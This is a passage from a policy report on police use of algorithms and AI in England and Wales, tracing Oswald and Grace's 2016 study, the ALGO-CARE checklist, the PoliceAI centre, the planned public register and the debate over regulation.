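However, the 70 tools can't be compared with the six forces, because one tool may serve many forces and one force may have many tools. The map also extends beyond the police to the rest of the justice system, and includes software for transcribing interviews, drafting witness statements and recognising faces. Unlike the 2016 study, it leaves out Scotland and Northern Ireland and covers only machine learning, which would exclude simple macros and any link-analysis software that follows fixed rules.

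Its method misses different things from an FOI survey. Researchers who talk to suppliers and officials can learn about trials that an FOI unit has never heard of, and they can ask what a vague description means. But they depend on public information and on what people choose to tell them. Both methods will miss a covert tool that nobody mentions. An FOI request at least goes to every force and requires a formal response, even from forces that would never volunteer for an interview.

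Temitope Lawal, the project report's lead author, calls it "the first systematic attempt to map that landscape", meaning AI across the criminal justice system. The claim is plausible if it refers to cataloguing individual tools from policing through to the courts. Oswald and Grace covered only police intelligence, and their article does not match most of the tools it describes to the forces that used them. But they did put the same question to every UK force and publish a count of the answers. The claim is wrong if it means that nobody had systematically asked which algorithms the police were using, because a member of the project's own team had done so ten years earlier.

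## The legal argument, the recommendations and what became of them

Oswald and Grace thought that the law was not ready for the algorithmic tools police forces had in 2016. Their argument starts with the Supreme Court's judgment on John Catt, a protester who wanted the Metropolitan Police to delete its records of him. Lord Sumption reasoned that the court could not consider the matter only from Catt's position, because restrictions on keeping such information would also hamper the police in dealing with terrorism, drug distribution and football hooliganism, which involved "far less benign spirits than Mr Catt".

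Oswald and Grace objected that the judgment could set too low a threshold for keeping information indefinitely, particularly when Catt felt the records associated him with violent extremists. They also thought the court had paid too little attention to data science, which can make a trivial record revealing.

A note that someone parked near a political meeting, for example, reveals very little by itself, but software that compares it with years of similar notes might reveal the driver's politics and friends. Under a law based only on how sensitive each item is, or whether it was already public, every note would seem harmless. The police must normally show that keeping or using personal information is necessary and proportionate, and Oswald and Grace wanted that test to cover what an algorithm could infer from the information. The law would then have to regulate how police intended to use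 information as well as how they acquired it.

This would be hard to apply when police first record something, because nobody knows what later software will find in it. It would be easier when a force wants to run an analysis and can say which data it will combine and why.

The results of an analysis also matter because police may act on them. Officers often need reasonable grounds for suspicion before they can search or arrest someone. The American legal scholar Elizabeth Joh had asked how far a computer's conclusion could supply the suspicion that US law requires for a search, and Oswald and Grace expected the same question to arise in Britain under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. Forecasts about areas could also affect individuals. Extra patrols in a predicted hotspot may lead to more arrests there, which would seem to confirm the prediction. The hotspot label may also become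 personal data about residents who don't know it exists.

Natural justice, the basic rules of fair decision-making, requires that people be able to understand and challenge significant decisions about their freedom. They can't do so if the software's supplier keeps its method secret, as Northpointe did with its reoffending scores. Even the police may not know what factors and biases the software contains. A full explanation may not help much either if it consists of correlations. A prisoner can see why a history of violence counts against parole, as the legal scholars Lyria Bennett Moses and Janet Chan pointed out, but a statistical pattern with no obvious causal link may explain nothing. Oswald and Grace suggested that secrecy about the method could also lead to challenges under the right to a fair trial.

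### Clare's Law

Oswald and Grace's main British example was a hypothetical tool for Clare's Law, under which police can warn someone about a partner's violent past. Police have to judge the risk before giving a warning, and the tool could search the records and estimate the danger. Oswald and Grace could see why a reliable tool would appeal to forces, and thought it might help if officers used it to complement their own judgement.

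They worried about a "hard" implementation, in which more of the decision was automated. If police disclosed a partner's record whenever a score passed a fixed threshold, the partner would lose some privacy because of a calculation that perhaps nobody in the force could explain, which might breach natural justice or the right to private and family life. Someone whose partner scored just below the threshold might not get a warning that an experienced officer would have given. Removing race from the data would not necessarily make the scores fair, because a model can still discriminate through other information.

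Whether an algorithm helps an officer or replaces one depends in practice on how the officer uses it. If the officer has the final say but never departs from the score, the score effectively determines the decision.

Human judgement is not obviously safer, though. Oswald later wrote *Data Analytics and Algorithmic Bias in Policing* (2019) with Alexander Babuta of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank. They cite reviews that found statistical forecasts consistently better than unstructured professional judgement under controlled conditions. But they warn that a tool can be accurate for a group and very inaccurate for particular people in it. Its predictions are also hard to check, because if police step in and no violence follows, nobody can tell whether the prediction was wrong or the intervention worked. These findings support using such a tool cautiously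 rather than ruling it out.

By 2019, according to Babuta and Oswald, Hampshire was developing a tool to assess the risk of domestic violence offending, which is a similar judgement for a different purpose.

### What the survey supports

The vague and uneven FOI replies are better evidence for the argument about openness than for the one about fairness. Many forces also had trouble finding discipline cases, which gave Oswald and Grace good reason to suggest an agreed disciplinary category for misusing intelligence, databases or algorithms.

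The replies contained no evidence that a tool had treated anyone unfairly, and only one force said that private companies had supplied its systems. The case against commercial secrecy therefore relied on examples from the United States, especially the journalism site ProPublica's reporting about Northpointe. The criticism of the law relied on the Catt judgment and on general legal principles, which apply however few forces have a tool. Commercial secrecy has since become a more pressing issue in Britain, where suppliers provided about half of the tools on the PROBabLE Futures map.

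### The recommendations

Oswald and Grace wanted statutory guidance on the algorithmic analysis of intelligence. The guidance would have to vary with the purpose of the analysis, because forecasting burglaries raises different problems from scoring a suspect.

Oswald and Grace supported a proposal by the US-based scholars Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz for an independent arbiter to check that the people designing an analytical system and those running it had suitably separate roles. They also wanted the arbiter to audit the methods, calculations and data so that people could challenge them. They suggested that public bodies might need advance approval for algorithms that assess risk or make decisions, as manufacturers do for medical devices. Contracts would require suppliers to disclose how their algorithms worked, in a form that investigators could use and pass on. Oswald and Grace also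 raised the possibility of using open-source algorithms by default.

Oswald and Grace accepted that police forces needed to keep operational details, methods and gaps in what they could do secret, and that criminals who learned what a system looked for might change their behaviour. Their model for disclosure was ViCLAS, a Canadian system for linking violent crimes. Its detailed workings are secret, but anyone can find an official explanation of what it is, who can use it, how to get access and what research exists. A similar explanation of each British tool would have answered much of the 2016 request.

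### ALGO-CARE

Oswald and Grace's later work is the clearest link between the study and police practice. They examined HART, Durham Constabulary's tool for predicting reoffending, with Sheena Urwin of the force and the criminologist Geoffrey Barnes. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (2018) proposed allowing police to use unproven algorithms in a controlled and time-limited way, which was more permissive than the advance approval suggested in 2016. But they also argued that some decisions should be free of algorithmic influence altogether, according to Privacy International's *Durham Constabulary experiments with predictive policing*.

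The group devised a checklist called ALGO-CARE, an acronym of its eight principles. A tool should be advisory, lawful, granular (detailed enough for its purpose), clear in its ownership, challengeable, accurate, responsible and explainable. Several of these principles turn points from the 2016 argument into checks a force can make. "Advisory", for instance, addresses the worry that a machine could displace an officer's judgement under Clare's Law.

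Grace (2019), in *How we're making algorithm policing safer and fairer*, reports that the NPCC had adopted the ALGO-CARE checklist as the national standard, and calls this the first time a senior police body had endorsed guidance on algorithms. This is the best documented influence from this line of work, although the NPCC adopted the checklist rather than the 2016 recommendations. Grace had a reason to present the adoption favourably, because the project was part of a submission to the Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment that rewards universities for research with effects outside academia.

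The standard seems to have had little immediate effect. In July 2019, less than three months after Grace's post, a police interviewee described the technology to Babuta and Oswald as a "patchwork quilt, uncoordinated and delivered to different standards". Their final report, RUSI's *Data Analytics and Algorithms in Policing in England and Wales* (2020), drew on 69 participants and found widespread concern about the lack of official national guidance. Such concern would be surprising if forces were already treating ALGO-CARE as a national standard. Sayer et al. (2025), in *RUDI*, called ALGO-CARE one of the most comprehensive frameworks available but still noted a lack of national guidelines.

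Oswald and Urwin (2017) also proposed the ALGO-CARE checklist to Parliament, in *Written evidence to Commons Science and Technology Committee inquiry into algorithms*, as a way of applying public law and human rights principles. The submission does not show that MPs acted on it. It is also unclear whether the 2016 article itself influenced Parliament or the Law Society, whose commission on algorithms in the justice system reported in 2019.

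### National guidance

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, had commissioned the RUSI research to help it write a code of practice. RUSI recommended principles that would apply to any technology, with a standard process for testing tools, legal and ethical advice from the start of each project, and continuing checks for discrimination. These recommendations are compatible with the 2016 call for rules that differed by purpose, because a standard process can still require stricter checks for a tool that scores people than for one that maps burglaries.

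In October 2025 the College of Policing's *New technology guidance and APPs published* announced national guidance on artificial intelligence, data ethics and data-driven technologies. It is professional guidance, whereas Oswald and Grace had asked for statutory guidance. The part for project leads, *Building AI-enabled tools and systems*, "does not introduce new obligations".

The College of Policing's *Deciding when to use AI* usefully suggests that each force keep a central register of the AI it uses. Almost a year after the guidance came out, Humberside Police was still saying it would have to consult departments across the force to list its systems.

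### PoliceAI

PoliceAI, the national centre that the government launched on 10 June 2026, is the closest thing so far to the arbiter. It has £75 million over three years and about 50 staff, according to the NPCC's *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice* (2026). The government promised in *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* that AI models would be independently tested for accuracy and bias.

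However, PoliceAI is less independent and less powerful than the arbiter Oswald and Grace wanted. The College of Policing hosts it, and the Home Office funds it and sets its annual objectives. It must also help forces adopt AI quickly, partly by paying set-up costs, so it will be assessing tools that it is also encouraging them to use.

According to the Home Office factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), chief officers decide when and how their forces use AI. PoliceAI provides evidence to inform those decisions, but makes no ethical judgements about whether a force should use a tool. The factsheet mentions no power to block a tool, so the arrangement is much weaker than the approval process for medical devices. The priorities for the first year include case files, evidence disclosure and CCTV analysis, but not the scores for individuals that most concerned Oswald and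 Grace.

Forces also still buy most of their own tools. In April 2026 the policing minister, Sarah Jones, was asked for a list of AI suppliers and replied that commercial arrangements were an operational matter. Her parliamentary answer is republished in Parallel Parliament's *National Crime Agency and Police* (2026). PoliceAI plans to work on national purchases with BlueLight Commercial, the police procurement body. That could eventually lead to common disclosure terms for suppliers, but the factsheet mentions only economies of scale.

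### The public register

The planned register of police AI resembles the ViCLAS model more closely. According to *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)*, it will explain what each tool does, why police use it, what the risks are and how forces reduce them. The government announced the register in January 2026. Five months later, PROBabLE Futures, the research project Oswald works on, published a report calling for one. Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (2026) says the register matches one of the report's central demands.

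PoliceAI is developing the register with CENTRIC, a research centre at Sheffield Hallam University, where Grace worked when the 2016 study came out. This connection does not show that the study influenced the register.

Ministers promised a first version by autumn 2026, but PoliceAI does not appear to have published it by 5 December. The Home Office has no comprehensive list of its own showing which forces have which tools, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*.

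The bigger concern is what the register will leave out. In June, officials were still agreeing a disclosure policy with police leaders and expected it to align with FOI exemptions. Most of the 2016 responses cited the exemption for security bodies, according to Oswald's blog post that year. If forces apply the exemptions as broadly to the register, it could omit many of the same tools, and readers would not know whether a missing entry meant a force had no tool or had withheld it. The register could still be an improvement if police published a basic description and withheld only the sensitive details, as in the Canadian example.

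Statewatch's *England and Wales* predicts that the register will be incomplete and suggests that filling it in will not be compulsory. The Home Office says it expects every chief constable to complete the register and "will act where this is not the case", but it does not say what it would do.

### The dispute over regulation

The government mainly argues that a national centre can carry out tests once for all forces, which would otherwise duplicate the work or lack the resources to do it. It says this will make standards more consistent. Police must already follow equality and data protection law, and chief officers answer to elected police and crime commissioners, though the government plans to abolish those posts. Ministers also cite a kidnapping case in which AI helped police review 800 hours of footage in three hours, which led to an early guilty plea. This is a good reason to use AI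 to sort evidence, but it does little to show whether police should use risk scores.

Statewatch objects that no specific law governs police use of AI in England and Wales. It quotes William Webster, who oversees police biometrics and surveillance cameras, as saying that forces buy powerful technology "without fully understanding the capabilities". Oswald and Grace had raised this possibility ten years earlier.

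The Metropolitan Police commissioner, Mark Rowley, has argued that forces should not have to wait for legislation each time they want to use a new technology. Anna Cardoso of Liberty agrees that waiting each time would be impractical. *Police use of AI* (Cardoso, 2026) instead calls for one adaptable legal framework and a regulator that could hold police to account, and would give PoliceAI regulatory powers. The disagreement is therefore more about whether a national body should be able to stop a force than about whether to have one.

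Cardoso argues that voluntary transparency has failed. In 2023, all chief officers in England and Wales signed a covenant to use AI transparently and responsibly, but on 2 December 2026 Cardoso told a London Assembly committee that few forces were using the government's transparency standard. Jaffer (2026) reports in *Low public trust in Met police AI as Palantir returns* that FOI requests were not producing enough information either.

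Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI* asks for mandatory independent testing, systems that outsiders can audit and a right to challenge decisions. These demands closely resemble the 2016 recommendations, but campaigners could easily have arrived at them from the cases they had seen rather than from the study.

The government also relies on local ethics arrangements, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Law and Order*. Some areas are adding them. *New Cambridgeshire panel to scrutinise police use of AI* (Elworthy, 2026) reports that independent experts will examine police AI in the county. But Avon and Somerset, one of the forces that disclosed a tool in 2016, shows the risk of relying on such bodies. An ethics committee said that year that the force must tell the public why and how it was making predictions. According to Cardoso, the force and Bristol City Council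 nevertheless built a database covering more than 90% of the city's population without telling residents, and used it to score adults and children for risk. They quietly shut down two of the models after years of use, when the scores proved inaccurate. In 2023 the force disclosed that its ethics group for AI had never met, because no model had raised a potential ethical issue.
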